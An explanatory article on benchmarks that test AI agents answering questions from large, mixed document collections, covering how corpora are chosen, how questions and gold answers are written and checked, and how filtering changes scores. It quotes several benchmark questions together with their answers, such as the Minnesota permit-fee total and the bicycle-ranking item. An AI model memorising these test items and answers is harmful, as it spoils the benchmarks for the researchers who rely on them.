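# Benchmarks for AI agents that answer questions from large, mixed document collections

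## What is being tested when an agent answers questions from a large document collection?

A document-collection benchmark is a standardized test for AI systems. Its builders assemble a fixed set of documents (the corpus), write questions whose answers lie in it, and record the answer to each that counts as correct (the gold answer). The system being tested receives the corpus and the questions and must work out the answers. The documents resemble the files of a company or government office, such as annual reports, tax forms, spreadsheets and scanned ledgers, and there are too many for a person to read in full just to answer one question.

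The core of the system is a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, and can therefore answer questions in ordinary prose. The model retains some information from its training text, which researchers call parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's numerical parameters. This knowledge is patchy on obscure figures and does not cover private files. Any other information has to reach the model through its context window, the amount of text it can take in at one time. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

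The usual way to get outside documents into a model's context window is retrieval-augmented generation. Software searches the corpus for passages that resemble the question and pastes the best few into the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the standard approach for information that a model could not have seen in training. In the basic version, the software searches only once. An agent is a language model that works in several steps with tools such as search, file reading and code, and chooses each step based on the result of the last one. The difference matters most when the first search finds only part of the information needed to answer the question.

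An answer is grounded when the supplied documents support it and the system drew it from them. A correct figure that a model produces from its training instead of the documents is therefore ungrounded. In *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), Databricks, a data and AI company, uses "grounded reasoning" for the whole process of navigating a large mixed corpus, retrieving what is relevant and analysing it.

### One question, four stages

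*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (Snowflake and co-authors, 2026) introduced MADQA, a benchmark of 2,250 questions over 800 PDF files. One question requires the agent to give the total excess permit revenue in Minnesota from 2014 to 2019, which is the amount cities collected in building permit fees beyond what they reported spending on inspections. The state's home builders have tracked this amount in a series of reports, but no single document covers all six years. The agent has to combine the 2018 report, which covers 2014 to 2018, with the 2019 report, which supplies the last year.

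The first step is *parsing*, which turns files into text and tables that a model can read. A PDF stores where marks go on a page but may not store which row and column a number belongs to, and a scan is only a picture. Parsing errors carry over unnoticed into every later step. Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA* mentions a system that read "508" as "608", an error that careful reasoning afterwards would not fix.

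The next step is *retrieval*, finding the documents and pages that bear on the question. Their wording may differ from the question's. Here, the question uses "excess revenue", while one of the two reports has a heading about "surpluses". The 2018 report could also mislead the agent, because it yields a plausible number on its own. The agent has to notice that the series stops a year short and look for the successor report.

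*Reading* means taking the right figures from the right pages. The permit reports list individual cities (Shakopee, for instance, with $3,222,541), so an agent can find the correct page and still take a figure from the wrong line.

The last step is to *compute* the answer. A statement from the Minnesota House of Representatives puts net permit revenue for 2014–2018 at at least $78 million, and Housing First Minnesota's *New report more than 42 million in excess permit fees collected* gives $42.5 million for 2019, for a total of roughly $120 million. This example needs only addition, but other benchmarks require more complex calculations. In OfficeQA Pro, 62% of the questions call for analysis beyond basic arithmetic, such as fitting a regression line.

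In practice, an agent repeats stages as it searches, reads, finds a gap and searches again. Distinguishing the stages still helps locate errors, because a wrong total looks the same whether a parser dropped a digit or the agent never opened a second report it needed.

Researchers call this kind of question multi-hop because its answer needs facts from several pages or documents. The MADQA paper formally defines the general task as follows. Given a corpus *C* and a question *q*, the system must return an answer *a* and an evidence set *E* of pages from *C* that entails *a*. *E* must be minimal, so that no smaller part of it would be enough. For the permit question, *E* must contain pages from both reports. The paper also requires that no single search query *q′* retrieve all the evidence (Retrieve(*q′*, *C*) ⊇ *E*), a condition meant to make the task one for agents.

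That condition is more an aim than a guarantee, as the builders acknowledge, and 82.7% of their questions are single-hop. When the evidence is one page, some query will nearly always retrieve it, and the difficulty is thinking of that query. Another condition is that the words of the answer must appear physically in the evidence. The permit question may not meet it, because the six-year total is a sum that neither report needs to print. The definition is best read as describing the typical case.

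The gold answer is the total according to the documents, though its definition and coverage are open to question. In *Cookie jar e mail inflames debate over Minnesota cities permit fees* (2025), a lobbyist for the cities objects that the builders compare permit revenue with inspection costs alone and leave out planning and zoning. On the 2018 forms, Minneapolis had a $2 million surplus by the builders' measure and a $4 million deficit on its other development work. According to the House statement, its figure covers only the cities that reported. An agent that disputed the definition would be marked wrong even if its objection were valid.

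### Mixed documents, and too many of them

Benchmark builders call a corpus heterogeneous when its documents differ in ways that force a reader to keep adjusting. The most visible difference is physical. The U.S. Treasury Bulletins behind OfficeQA Pro are scans of printed pages until 1996 and digital files afterwards, so the quality of the recognized text changes partway through the archive. Tables appear alongside prose, often with headings nested several levels deep and footnotes that qualify the numbers. In MADQA, running text alone is enough for only about 42% of the questions; the others benefit from understanding a form, a table or something purely visual. One such question is which state scored highest for policies and programs in a 2015 ranking of bicycle-friendly states. The document shows the score as a shade of blue, so a text search cannot find the answer, which is Minnesota.

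Differences in meaning are harder to see. In an easy question from the original OfficeQA, the agent has to find U.S. defense spending for the calendar year 1940. The table has totals for earlier years, but those are fiscal years, so the agent must add up the monthly figures for 1940. Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2* describes an even more varied archive of federal accounts from 1793 to 2024, in which the same financial concept may change its name, unit, place in the table and the period it covers. The early volumes use the long s, wide foldout tables and "do." for "ditto". To total John Jay's pay as Chief Justice for the second half of 1793, an agent has to understand "do." and add only two of the four payments on the page.

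Some benchmarks with mixed sources do not test every stage. *AGORA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws on reports, yearbooks and spreadsheets from eight professional fields, and keeps the inconsistencies in terminology, units and dates that an agent must resolve before it can calculate. But it supplies all the files already converted to plain text, so it tests retrieval, reading and calculation, not parsing.

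The collections are also very large. MADQA's 18,619 pages come to 12.2 million tokens, about twelve times what a one-million-token context window can hold, and the smallest of AGORA's eight collections is 22 million tokens. An agent could in principle read a collection in parts, but it would have to reread every page for every question, and the early pages would drop out of the window long before it reached the last ones. So it has to choose which pages to open before it knows what they contain, which is the main difference between this task and ordinary reading comprehension.

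MADQA tested how well a simple word search could find the evidence pages by taking words from each question and looking for pages that contain them. Single words matched a median of 4,125 pages, of which 0.03% were evidence pages. Pairs of adjacent words cut the median to 24 pages, and runs of three words cut it to one, but the three-word searches missed about half of the evidence. The paper concludes that the benchmark requires semantic understanding and cannot be solved by keyword matching. That seems a little strong, because the two-word searches still caught 86% of the evidence pages, and an agent can easily open 24 pages. The results do show that an agent can't answer from the matches without reading and judging them.

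### From Wikipedia paragraphs to whole archives

Multi-hop questions are the oldest part of this task. In early reading-comprehension datasets, a system could usually answer by matching the question to one sentence. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, collected about 113,000 questions by showing crowd workers pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and asking for questions that needed both. For example, to answer when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born, a system must first establish that he is Thom Yorke. The workers also marked the sentences that supported each answer, an early form of today's evidence sets. In one version of the test, the system received the two right paragraphs mixed with eight decoys, and in another it had to search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. Benchmarks thus already tested search over a large corpus by 2018, although that corpus was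 clean, uniform and cut into short pieces.

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) wrote in *MuSiQue* that existing multi-hop sets could largely be solved through shortcuts that skip hops. They built their own set by chaining single questions together, keeping a chain only if no later link could be answered without the one before it (*ConRAG*, 2026). For example, to name the currency used where Billy Giles died, a system must first find out where he died. A model that reasons over one hop at a time scored 30 points lower on MuSiQue than on the older sets. Each question came with 20 paragraphs, so MuSiQue left out most of the searching.

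*Fact, Fetch, and Reason* (2024) introduced FRAMES, a benchmark that scores retrieval, factual accuracy and reasoning together. According to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), it has 824 questions, each drawing on two to fifteen Wikipedia articles, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro (the May 2024 version) answered 66% of them correctly with a multi-step search. The same model answered 40% correctly with no search. Models' training data includes Wikipedia, so questions based on it are a poor test of whether a system uses the documents it is given.

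A separate line of work treated documents as images. *DocVQA* (Mathew, Karatzas and Jawahar, 2020) posed 50,000 questions on more than 12,000 page images, and the models of the day fell furthest behind people when the answer depended on the structure of the page. *Document Visual Question Answering Challenge 2020* (Mathew, Tito and colleagues, 2020) reports on a contest held the same year, which included a search task over 14,362 images. That collection is still a respectable size, but the task had just 20 questions, and every image followed the same template. MMLongBench-Doc appeared four years later. *SynthDocBench* (2026) describes it as the first test of long PDFs with interleaved text and visuals, and *Sculpting the Vector Space* (2026) reports that it has 1,082 questions on 135 documents averaging 47.5 pages. Each question concerned one document, and the system was told which one.

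FinanceBench (2023) asks about documents that professionals use, the filings that American public companies make to their regulator. The full set has over 10,000 questions with answers and evidence. According to *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), GPT-4-Turbo with retrieval answered 81% of questions incorrectly or declined to answer them. *AgenticRAG* (2026) reports that the filings behind the 150 questions it used average 143 pages, but each question requires only one filing.

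Databricks combined these lines of work in late 2025 with OfficeQA, which gave agents about 89,000 pages of Treasury Bulletins and required them to find the roughly two bulletins needed to answer a typical question. OfficeQA Pro and MADQA followed in March 2026, and AGORA in June.

### Two neighbouring kinds of test

Long-context tests also use a lot of text, up to 128,000 tokens in MMLongBench, a successor to MMLongBench-Doc. However, the whole text fits in the prompt, so a wrong answer comes from a failure to read or reason, never from looking in the wrong place. *OfficeQA Pro* criticizes GDPval for the same reason. GDPval tests professional tasks, but it supplies fewer than two files per task on average and puts them straight into the prompt.

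BrowseComp, the best-known open-web test, has agents answer 1,266 questions by searching the live web. Pages there change or vanish, and nobody can list all the places where an answer might be found. Guo and colleagues chose a frozen collection partly because the evidence stays the same, so another laboratory can repeat the test later. A closed corpus also allows questions whose answers are missing, which an agent could hardly ever confirm on the open web. Sun and colleagues include such questions, and the correct response is to recognize that the information is missing.

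Some benchmarks also test whether an agent can find information outside the collection. MADQA treats any reliance on outside facts as an error, and AGORA's agents may use only the collection that comes with the question. But 22% of OfficeQA Pro's questions need a value from the internet, such as a historical exchange rate, as do about 10% of the questions in its successor. An agent can fail these questions by taking the wrong value from a website, even if it handles the archive perfectly.

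## Which documents should the test be built from?

Benchmark builders must choose documents before writing questions. Databricks built OfficeQA Pro from one long archive and its successor, V2, from another. MADQA uses PDFs from many publishers, and AGORA has a separate collection for each of eight professional fields. *CorporateBench* (Hamilton, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses files generated for four invented companies.

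| Benchmark | Documents | Size | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OfficeQA Pro* | U.S. Treasury Bulletins from 1939 on | 89,000 pages | PDFs or parsed text |
| OfficeQA Pro V2, from Databricks | U.S. federal accounts, 1793–2024 | about 1,400 PDFs, 120,000 pages | PDFs or parsed text |
| MADQA, from *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* | Public PDFs in 13 domains | 800 PDFs, 18,619 pages | PDFs |
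| AGORA, from Guo and colleagues | Reports, yearbooks and tables in eight fields | 9,664 files, 372 million tokens | Plain text |
| *CorporateBench* | Emails, agendas, minutes and calendar entries of four invented firms | 353 to 232,692 documents per firm | Plain text |

### One archive or many sources

The Treasury Bulletin came out monthly from 1939 to 1982 and quarterly after that, in issues of 100 to 200 pages. The archive contains more than 26 million numbers, and the Treasury often revised its statistics months or years after first printing them, according to *OfficeQA Pro*. A search for one figure can therefore turn up many pages that look right, some with outdated values. An archive of unrelated documents would be easier to search, because the topic alone would often identify the file.

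How an archive is organized also affects how much searching a question takes. A single bulletin can print a long series, so an OfficeQA Pro question about income tax receipts from 1929 to 1942 needs only one issue. The accounts behind V2 are more scattered, so fitting a trend to Medicare spending from 1990 to 1994 requires opening five annual statements and using revised figures in place of those first reported. V2's questions draw on 6.7 documents on average, according to Databricks, compared with about two in OfficeQA Pro. The layout of V2's documents also changes more over the years. Tables from the 1790s are often rows of text, the mid-nineteenth-century accounts are two-page ledgers, and charts appear only in the modern reports.

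Databricks built V2 because it could not tell whether rising scores on the first benchmark reflected a general skill or progress on one archive. The Treasury was about to release the federal accounts as a single dataset for the first time, so Databricks could use them as an unfamiliar corpus in a competition between 11 academic teams. This is a reasonable test of how agents cope with new files, but it is narrow because both archives consist largely of financial tables from the same department. An agent that has learned how the Treasury revises its figures can use that knowledge in both.

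For more variety, MADQA uses 800 PDFs picked by hand from DocumentCloud, a public site where journalists and others post source documents. The PDFs are sorted into 63 categories within 13 domains. The selection deliberately includes clusters of up to 30 related files, such as successive reports in a series or the menus of different restaurants. Without these clusters, there would be little to compare across documents and few similar but wrong documents to confuse a search.

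The median MADQA document has five pages, but the longest has 859, so the collection is less varied by page than by file. Financial and tax documents make up about a fifth of the files but almost half of the pages. About a quarter of the questions are on these documents, which is closer to their share of files than to their share of pages.

*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* also stresses that its documents are "fresh", meaning that the builders, unlike some others, did not take them from older benchmarks. The files were already public, though, so a model may have been trained on them.

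For AGORA, Guo and colleagues started from occupations, drawing eight fields from several classification systems, including the American O*NET and a Chinese national standard. A search agent then proposed documents from the web, which the researchers checked and downloaded. Each question comes with the collection for its field, and the collections differ greatly in the number and length of their files. Finance has 5,966 files averaging about 20,000 tokens, while agriculture, resources and energy has 118 files averaging over 300,000. Much of the work is probably choosing the right file in finance, and finding the right place within a very long file in agriculture.

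Guo and colleagues argue that a single-source benchmark may reward agents for fitting one publisher's quirks. Their June 2026 results partly support this. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score but came fourth in finance, and GPT-5.5 beat it in law and technology. Each field has few questions, so some of these reversals could be chance. In finance, GLM-5.1 came first with 22 correct answers out of 39, and Gemini had 16. Chance is a less likely explanation for the business result, where Gemini answered 36 of 50 questions correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 19. Gemini would have scored far above GPT-5.5 on a benchmark made only of business files, but slightly below it on one made only of legal files.

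### An invented company

Companies rarely share their files, which would be the obvious material for a test of office work. *OrgForge* (2026), which describes a system for simulating a company's records, notes that real datasets with well-established answers often carry legal limits on redistribution. A language model can write a company's files instead, but it makes up details as it goes, so one document contradicts another and nobody can say which answer is correct.

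Hamilton and colleagues avoid such contradictions by settling the facts before they generate any documents. They first define an ontology, which lists the kinds of things a company contains (departments, teams, employees, projects, tasks and meetings) and how these can be related. They then generate a staff hierarchy and simulate a 90-day quarter, in which tasks and meetings take place and the hierarchy changes. This produces a knowledge graph, a large set of linked facts that includes relationships over time. They check the graph against the ontology.

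The builders generate the emails, agendas, minutes and calendar entries only after they have built the graph, and they base each document on pieces of text derived from it. If an employee changes teams in the sixth week, the graph records the move, and any document that mentions her team uses that record. An agenda from the third week and minutes from the ninth can therefore name different teams and both be right. The builders also vary the topics, the employees' personalities and the level of formality so that the documents do not all sound alike.

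The builders took the gold answers from the same graph, using database queries that they verified by hand. Nobody has to read the whole collection to establish the answers, which makes very large collections practical. The smallest firm, the technology company Zenith, has 12 employees and 353 documents. The media company StreamVibe has 122 employees and 3,925 documents, and the pharmaceutical company Biocure has 1,110 employees and 26,492 documents. The largest, the finance company Pound, has 10,210 employees and 232,692 documents.

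Hamilton and colleagues tested five language models and found that they did worse as the collections approached realistic size. Part of the decline may come from the test's limits on searching. Each search returns ten documents, and a model can make at most five tool calls per question, so it sees at most 50 documents. That is a seventh of Zenith's files but only about one in 4,650 of Pound's. AGORA's agents, by comparison, get up to 200 turns.

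The firms differ in industry as well as size, and a question that asks for a list of employees or meetings may well have a longer answer at Pound than at Zenith. A cleaner experiment keeps the questions the same and enlarges only the archive. Guo and colleagues did this by merging AGORA's eight collections into one, and GPT-5.5's accuracy fell there too. So a larger collection probably makes the task harder, but CorporateBench alone cannot show how much harder.

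The larger firms are not fully realistic either. Hamilton and colleagues modelled the structure of their emails on the Enron corpus, which contains about 500,000 emails from 150 employees. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission released it while investigating the energy company (*EmailBench*, 2026). That is more than 3,000 emails per person, though over several years. Pound has about 23 documents per employee for its whole quarter, or one every four days, which is very few for a company with such a large staff.

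The guaranteed consistency makes the test less realistic in another way. Real files contain typing errors, competing definitions and figures that someone corrected in one place but not in another. In CorporateBench, a document can be out of date, but by design it should not be wrong, so an agent does not have to decide which of two conflicting records to trust. *WinSyn* (2026), which presents another generator of workplace data, describes the real task as partly a matter of working out an organization's state from incomplete, scattered and sometimes conflicting evidence.

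A test built from a generated company can also be too easy. In *SynthCorp* (2026), simulated business events change a firm's database tables and policy documents together, and a log records where every fact came from. *SynthCorp* reports that many of the resulting tasks are relatively simple for the best models, although these models still fail some tasks that combine several events. Adding documents does not necessarily make the test harder. The invented company of Sun and colleagues has 500,000 documents, more than twice as many as Pound, from nine types of source, but they leave for future work the questions in which one search result reveals what to look for next.

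*CorpusQA* (2026) tries to combine real documents with computed answers. Its builders collect real PDFs, have several models extract the figures, and keep the values the models agree on. A program then calculates the answers from these values, and the models under test receive the original documents. The paper says this ensures "100% factual accuracy", which is too strong, because several models can misread a blurred digit in the same way.

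The method also favours certain documents. CorpusQA keeps only files with at least 10,240 tokens and plenty of tables and numbers. MADQA's pages average about 655 tokens, so the minimum length would be about 16 pages, and more than half of MADQA's documents would be too short.

### Public documents in place of private ones

OfficeQA Pro uses only documents published by the Treasury, and AGORA uses documents from the open web, although Databricks calls the first an enterprise benchmark and Guo and colleagues describe the second as a test of reasoning over internal archives. People write differently for the public than for colleagues. An official yearbook has a full title, defines its terms and explains its units in notes, because it is written for strangers. Someone writing to a colleague may mention "the revised version" of a budget and assume the colleague knows which one. Agents that do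 well on yearbooks may still struggle with messages like this.

CorporateBench includes the emails and minutes that public collections mostly lack, but its emails are modeled on those of a single company, Enron, from around 2001. EmailBench also started from the Enron corpus, though it uses 65 newly written messages instead of the originals. Workplaces have since moved much of their discussion to chat and ticketing systems, which the Enron emails cannot represent.

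A few benchmarks use real private material. Turing, which supplied some of the annotators for OfficeQA Pro, says CompanyBench uses a real financial technology company's data warehouse, policy documents, emails, chat messages and customer-support records. *EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds its tasks from proprietary records of real workplace sessions. Models are much less likely to have been trained on such files than on old Treasury Bulletins. If the files have to stay confidential, however, other researchers cannot inspect the documents behind a disputed answer or run the test themselves.

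The public collections also lean heavily towards American and English-language documents. Both OfficeQA archives are American federal records, and MADQA's examples include building permits from Minnesota and lesson plans from New Mexico. AGORA has some documents in other languages, but all its questions are in English. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their eight fields do not cover every kind of workplace. A company with contracts in Polish or invoices in Japanese can learn little from these benchmarks about how an agent would handle its files.

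### Fixing a piece of the web

A benchmark can also pair questions written for the open web with a fixed set of documents. BrowseComp-Plus, a 2025 adaptation of BrowseComp, replaces the live web with about 100,000 saved documents. These include documents that support the answers and misleading ones that a search might return. Every agent then searches the same documents, and researchers can swap one search engine for another and measure the effect.

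Such a small sample may make searching too easy. *Q2D-Web* (Bykov, 2026) provides some evidence on this from a much larger collection of 190 million web documents. The benchmark tests search engines instead of whole agents, using 70,000 queries in ten languages, which AI agents reworded from real users' questions. Bykov shrank the collection to a third of its size by keeping the documents that the tested search engines ranked highest. The engines still placed in the same order, and their recall, the share of relevant documents found among the first thousand results, rose by only 3 to 7 percentage points.

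This suggests that a fixed corpus can be much smaller than the web if it keeps the pages most likely to mislead a search. A random third would probably have been easier, because it would have left out most of those pages. The experiment doesn't show that a collection as small as BrowseComp-Plus's would be enough, because it still used 63 million documents.

At this scale, nobody can check every document for relevance. Bykov instead used the pages that agents had cited and the rankings of a working search service, then combined them with judgements by language models. The 13 search engines ranked in much the same order whichever set of labels he used. Incomplete checking is less of a problem for builders who start with a question and save the pages that answer it, but they can still miss a page that supports the answer.

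### How preparing the files changes the test

The form in which an agent receives documents can change which skills a benchmark tests. Many scanned PDFs have a text layer, a hidden transcript that software added to make the file searchable. An agent can copy this text without examining the page. Databricks removed the text layers from the Treasury Bulletins to make agents interpret the pages. Removing the text probably changes little for old scans with poor transcripts, but where the text was accurate, it makes the test harder than the office task it represents, since an employee would use the text.

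When agents work from the raw PDFs, their OfficeQA Pro scores partly reflect how well they choose and operate PDF-reading programs, so the benchmark is not an exact test of whether a model can read a page. In trial runs, the agents spent most of their time installing such programs and often took hours over a question, so Databricks installed a set of them in advance. In the main tests of March 2026, the agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all used separate programs to read the pages, and none tried to use the model's own vision.

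AGORA's agents don't have to convert documents themselves. Guo and colleagues converted the PDFs with dots.ocr, a model that transcribes page images and their layout, and put each collection into a single folder of text files named after their source and title. They also generated the questions from the converted text, so the test can't detect conversion errors. If dots.ocr had misread a digit, the error would probably have passed into the gold answer, and an agent that used the same digit would have been marked correct. The question would still test search and calculation fairly. CorporateBench's documents were plain text from the start, so they have no conversion errors.

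Conversion can also remove what a question asks about. Databricks offers a parsed version of its Treasury Bulletins, and agents are faster and more accurate with it overall. But this version leaves out the figures, and agents struggled with the 3% of questions that depend on reading a chart. In V2, 7% of questions depend on charts or other figures.

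## How are the questions written, and how are the correct answers established?

People wrote the questions for OfficeQA Pro and MADQA, agents wrote those for AGORA and OfficeQA Pro V2, and CorporateBench's questions come from a database. If a gold answer is wrong, an agent that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the builders check the gold answers in several ways. Most builders also remove or reword some questions to make the test harder, which can change an agent's score by more than 20 percentage points.

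### Questions written by people

Databricks staff wrote the first OfficeQA questions, and annotators from two data-labelling companies, SuperAnnotate and Turing, wrote more using these as samples. The annotators had to base each question on the Treasury Bulletins, avoid trivia and word the question unambiguously. A question about spending, for example, had to specify whether it meant fiscal or calendar years, and whether to adjust the dollars for inflation. USAFacts, a non-profit that analyses government data, reviewed the questions to see whether a real analyst might ask them.

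*OfficeQA Pro* describes two kinds of check on the answers. In the first, a new annotator answered each question from the PDF pages its author had used, and a third annotator reviewed the question if the two answers differed. This catches mistakes in reading and arithmetic, which are common with such material. In a later trial, three annotators who had helped create the benchmark matched the gold answer only about half the time, even when given the right pages. The check can miss errors in the choice of pages, because the new annotator saw only the ones the author had chosen. If the author had missed a later bulletin with a revised figure, both would have used the outdated figure and agreed.

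The other check can find such errors because it uses agents that search the archive for themselves. In two rounds, reviewers examined the questions on which agents gave conflicting answers. Sometimes an agent had made a mistake. Sometimes the question's wording allowed both the agent's answer and the gold answer, so the reviewers rewrote the question. Sometimes the agent was right and the gold answer was wrong, so they corrected the gold answer. This check can still miss an error if every agent makes it too. Databricks revised some questions after releasing the benchmark, partly at the suggestion of outside users.

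MADQA's builders hired a labelling company whose employees had experience with questions about PDFs. According to *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?*, 20 candidates first annotated the same documents, and GPT-5 tried to answer each question from the pages the candidate had marked as evidence. When it failed, a person checked the question. Only candidates with no errors in this review went on to write for the benchmark. The whole effort took more than 1,200 hours, or about half an hour for each of the 2,250 questions.

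Under the guidelines, annotators had to make each question precise without revealing where the answer is. "What is the title of this document?" makes no sense in a collection of 800 documents, and a question about the email address on page 4 reveals where to look. An acceptable question asks for the email address of Site Director William Wood. An annotator who writes this question assumes that the collection contains only one such person, but could not confirm that without searching all 18,619 pages. Such a question may therefore have a second good answer in a file the annotator never opened.

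The annotators also aimed to make about a fifth of the questions multi-hop, and the guidelines described three patterns for these. A bridging question requires finding one fact before looking for another, such as "What is the national bird of the country with a negative carbon footprint?" A comparison question compares values from different documents. A common-property question asks what meets two conditions, such as who has won both an Olympic medal and a Nobel Prize.

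After assembling the first version, the builders reviewed every question that all the tested models and all the people in a human trial got wrong. They replaced less than 1% of the gold answers, mostly because of typos, and extended fewer than 5%, mostly by adding optional detail. This is an efficient way to look for errors, but it misses any wrong gold answer that even one model matched.

The builders chose human authors because they think a model may write questions that suit similar models. Even if people check every question, they argue, the model still determines which kinds of question the test contains. The concern is reasonable, but the paper does not test it. AGORA offers some evidence against a large effect. An agent built on OpenAI's Codex wrote its questions, yet Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on them than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. However, AGORA also used GPT-5.5 to filter out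 easy questions, which could have cancelled out any advantage GPT-5.5 had.

### Questions written by agents

Guo and colleagues start by scoring passages from AGORA's documents with a simple formula. A passage gets points for containing many numbers, for including tables and, if it comes from a spreadsheet, for covering many years. The 100 highest-scoring passages in each field become starting points for questions. This suits a benchmark in which every answer is a number, but it also favours statistics in fields like law, where much of the work is interpreting text.

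In the drafting stage, the agent receives one of these passages, a search tool and a set of rules, such as a minimum number of hops. It looks for related facts in other files from the same field. It then writes a question, the reasoning that leads to the answer, and code that checks the calculation. In the refinement stage, the agent tries to answer the question, checks that the question, reasoning and answer are consistent, and rewrites whatever fails. An obfuscation stage then rewords anything that would lead too quickly to the source.

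After the filters remove questions that are too easy, a reviewing agent has two other agents solve each remaining one. The blind solver sees only the question, while the guided solver also sees the reasoning but not the gold answer. If the guided solver can't reach the gold answer, the reasoning probably contains an error or skips a step. If the blind solver reaches a different answer through sensible reasoning, the question is probably ambiguous. The reviewer compares their work, including the files they opened, and decides whether the question is usable. Human annotators then check the questions that pass, which leaves 362.

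Guo and colleagues later checked the gold answers on a sample of 40 questions. Graduate researchers who had not seen the gold answers reached the same answer on 33 of the questions. They then reviewed all 40 with the builders' reasoning in hand and confirmed every gold answer. The 33 independent matches are stronger evidence, because someone who follows the builders' reasoning tends to adopt their reading of the question. Even a perfect result on 40 questions is statistically compatible with an error rate of up to about 7%, or about 26 wrong answers in the full benchmark.

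Databricks changed its method for V2 because writing questions by hand had been slow and expensive. For each question, the software randomly picks a time period, method of analysis, number of source documents and topic. An agent searches the federal accounts for evidence that fits and writes a question with a traceable chain of reasoning. Other agents then try to solve it from scratch, and a verification agent reviews their solutions. People then examine each question alongside solutions from other leading models, and keep it only if both its interpretation and its answer are beyond doubt. Databricks ended up with 90 questions.

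This method may exclude some fair but very hard questions, because a question is less likely to pass if none of the solvers can reach the answer and confirm it. Such questions evidently passed AGORA's checks, since 56 of its 362 questions went unsolved by all eight tested models. Some of these may be hard and others may have wrong gold answers, but the scores alone don't show which.

The two Databricks publications also seem to count sources in different units. *OfficeQA Pro* reports that 11% of its questions need three or more bulletins, while the V2 announcement reports that 62.4% of the same questions need four or more "sources". Both figures can't refer to bulletins, because any question that needs four bulletins also needs three. Also, if 62.4% of the questions needed at least four bulletins, the average would be at least 2.9 bulletins per question, but Databricks gives it as about two.

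The 62.4% probably refers to pages, since a chart in *OfficeQA Pro* shows how many questions need more than three distinct pages. V2's 74.4% probably refers to documents, because that fits the median of 5.5 documents per question. If so, 74.4% of V2's questions need four or more documents, compared with at most 11% in OfficeQA Pro. That increase is much larger than the announcement's comparison of 74.4% with 62.4% suggests.

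### Questions derived from a database

CorporateBench's questions come from templates with blanks for details such as names and dates. A template might ask which team an employee belonged to on a certain day. Software fills in the blanks from the company's knowledge graph, and the answers come from the hand-checked queries. Hamilton and colleagues produced 3,000 questions, with 250 of each of three kinds for each of the four companies. The first kind concerns employees, relationships and time, the second concerns the topics of documents, and the third combines the two.

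A mistake in a template's query can produce wrong answers for every question made from that template, so it can do more harm than a human author's mistake in a single question. Even a correct query guarantees only that the answer matches the database. For the question to be fair, the emails and minutes must also contain the necessary facts, because they are all the agent has access to.

### Rewording questions to hide the source

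A question can make the search too easy in two ways, which Guo and colleagues call lexical and structural leakage. In lexical leakage, the question's words bring up the evidence within one or two searches. In structural leakage, the question names something the agent should have to work out, such as the company that meets a certain condition. AGORA's builders test for both. When a question fails, their agent replaces the revealing names with descriptions and tests the question again.

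Some rewording is realistic, because people often don't know what words a document uses, but AGORA's descriptions can be stranger than what a colleague would write. One business question refers to "the card-acceptance security rulebook used by sales environments", which is probably PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard. A finance question is about companies in "an upstream animal-protein group", apparently meaning livestock farmers. An agent that could handle the documents well may still fail such a question because it doesn't recognize what the description refers to. Giving agents the same questions with and without the rewording would be an easy way to measure this effect.

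The questions are odd partly because they are obfuscated and partly because they combine facts that have little to do with each other. The business question takes the average of four percentages about broadband, subtracts an older growth rate, and divides the result by the number of main requirements in the security standard. The answer is 2.463 percentage points per requirement. A retailer would have no use for this number even if the question were worded plainly. The drafting rules are a likely cause, because they require several hops between files and an agent can meet that requirement by joining barely related facts.

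V2's topics come from a list that Databricks and USAFacts drew up to reflect what analysts would naturally ask about the federal accounts. A budget analyst could well ask its question about how fast Medicare spending grew in the early 1990s. But the list controls only the topic, and the software chooses the method of analysis at random. Another V2 question has a sensible subject, the combined spending of five agencies, but it asks for a forecast of the 1989 total from eight annual reports using a specified statistical technique, which hardly anyone needs today.

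### Removing questions that models can answer from memory

In a closed-book filter, the builders put each question to one or more models without files or a search tool, and discard it if a model answers correctly. For OfficeQA, Databricks used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and found that models had memorized a surprising range of old financial statistics. Some could give an average interest rate implied by Treasury bond yields in December 1995 to two decimal places. For V2, Databricks also removed questions that could be answered by web search alone, which matters because government accounts are public.

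The filter lowers scores, though usually not by much. If a model remembers the answers to 10% of the questions and can work out 60% of the others from the documents, it scores 64% before the filter and 60% afterwards. The lower score is a better measure of how well the model uses documents.

The filter removes only questions that the chosen models can answer from memory. AGORA used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so a question that GPT-5.5 could answer from memory but DeepSeek-V4-Pro could not would stay in the test. The filter also becomes less effective over time. By March 2026, newer models could answer some of the OfficeQA questions that had passed it a few months earlier. MADQA instead kept the questions a filter would remove and measured how many answers models could guess. CorporateBench hardly needs such a filter, because models cannot have memorized facts about its fictional company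 and employees.

### Removing questions that agents already solve

After the closed-book filter, OfficeQA had 246 questions. Databricks gave them to two agents, one running on Claude Opus 4.5 and the other on GPT-5.1, together with a parsed version of the bulletins. Databricks labelled the 113 questions that both agents answered correctly "easy" and set them aside. The other 133 became OfficeQA Pro. The easy questions tend to need fewer pages and simpler arithmetic.

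This step has a large effect on scores. If an agent solves a share *e* of the easy questions and a share *p* of the Pro questions, its score on the full set is

(113*e* + 133*p*) / 246.

An agent that solves all 113 easy questions and 40% of the rest would score about 68% on the full set (166 of 246), but only 40% on OfficeQA Pro, which excludes the easy questions. The 28-point difference comes entirely from the choice of questions. The Pro score is useful for comparing strong agents, because questions they all solve can't separate them, but the full-set score is a better guide to how often the agent would be right on the kinds of question the annotators wrote.

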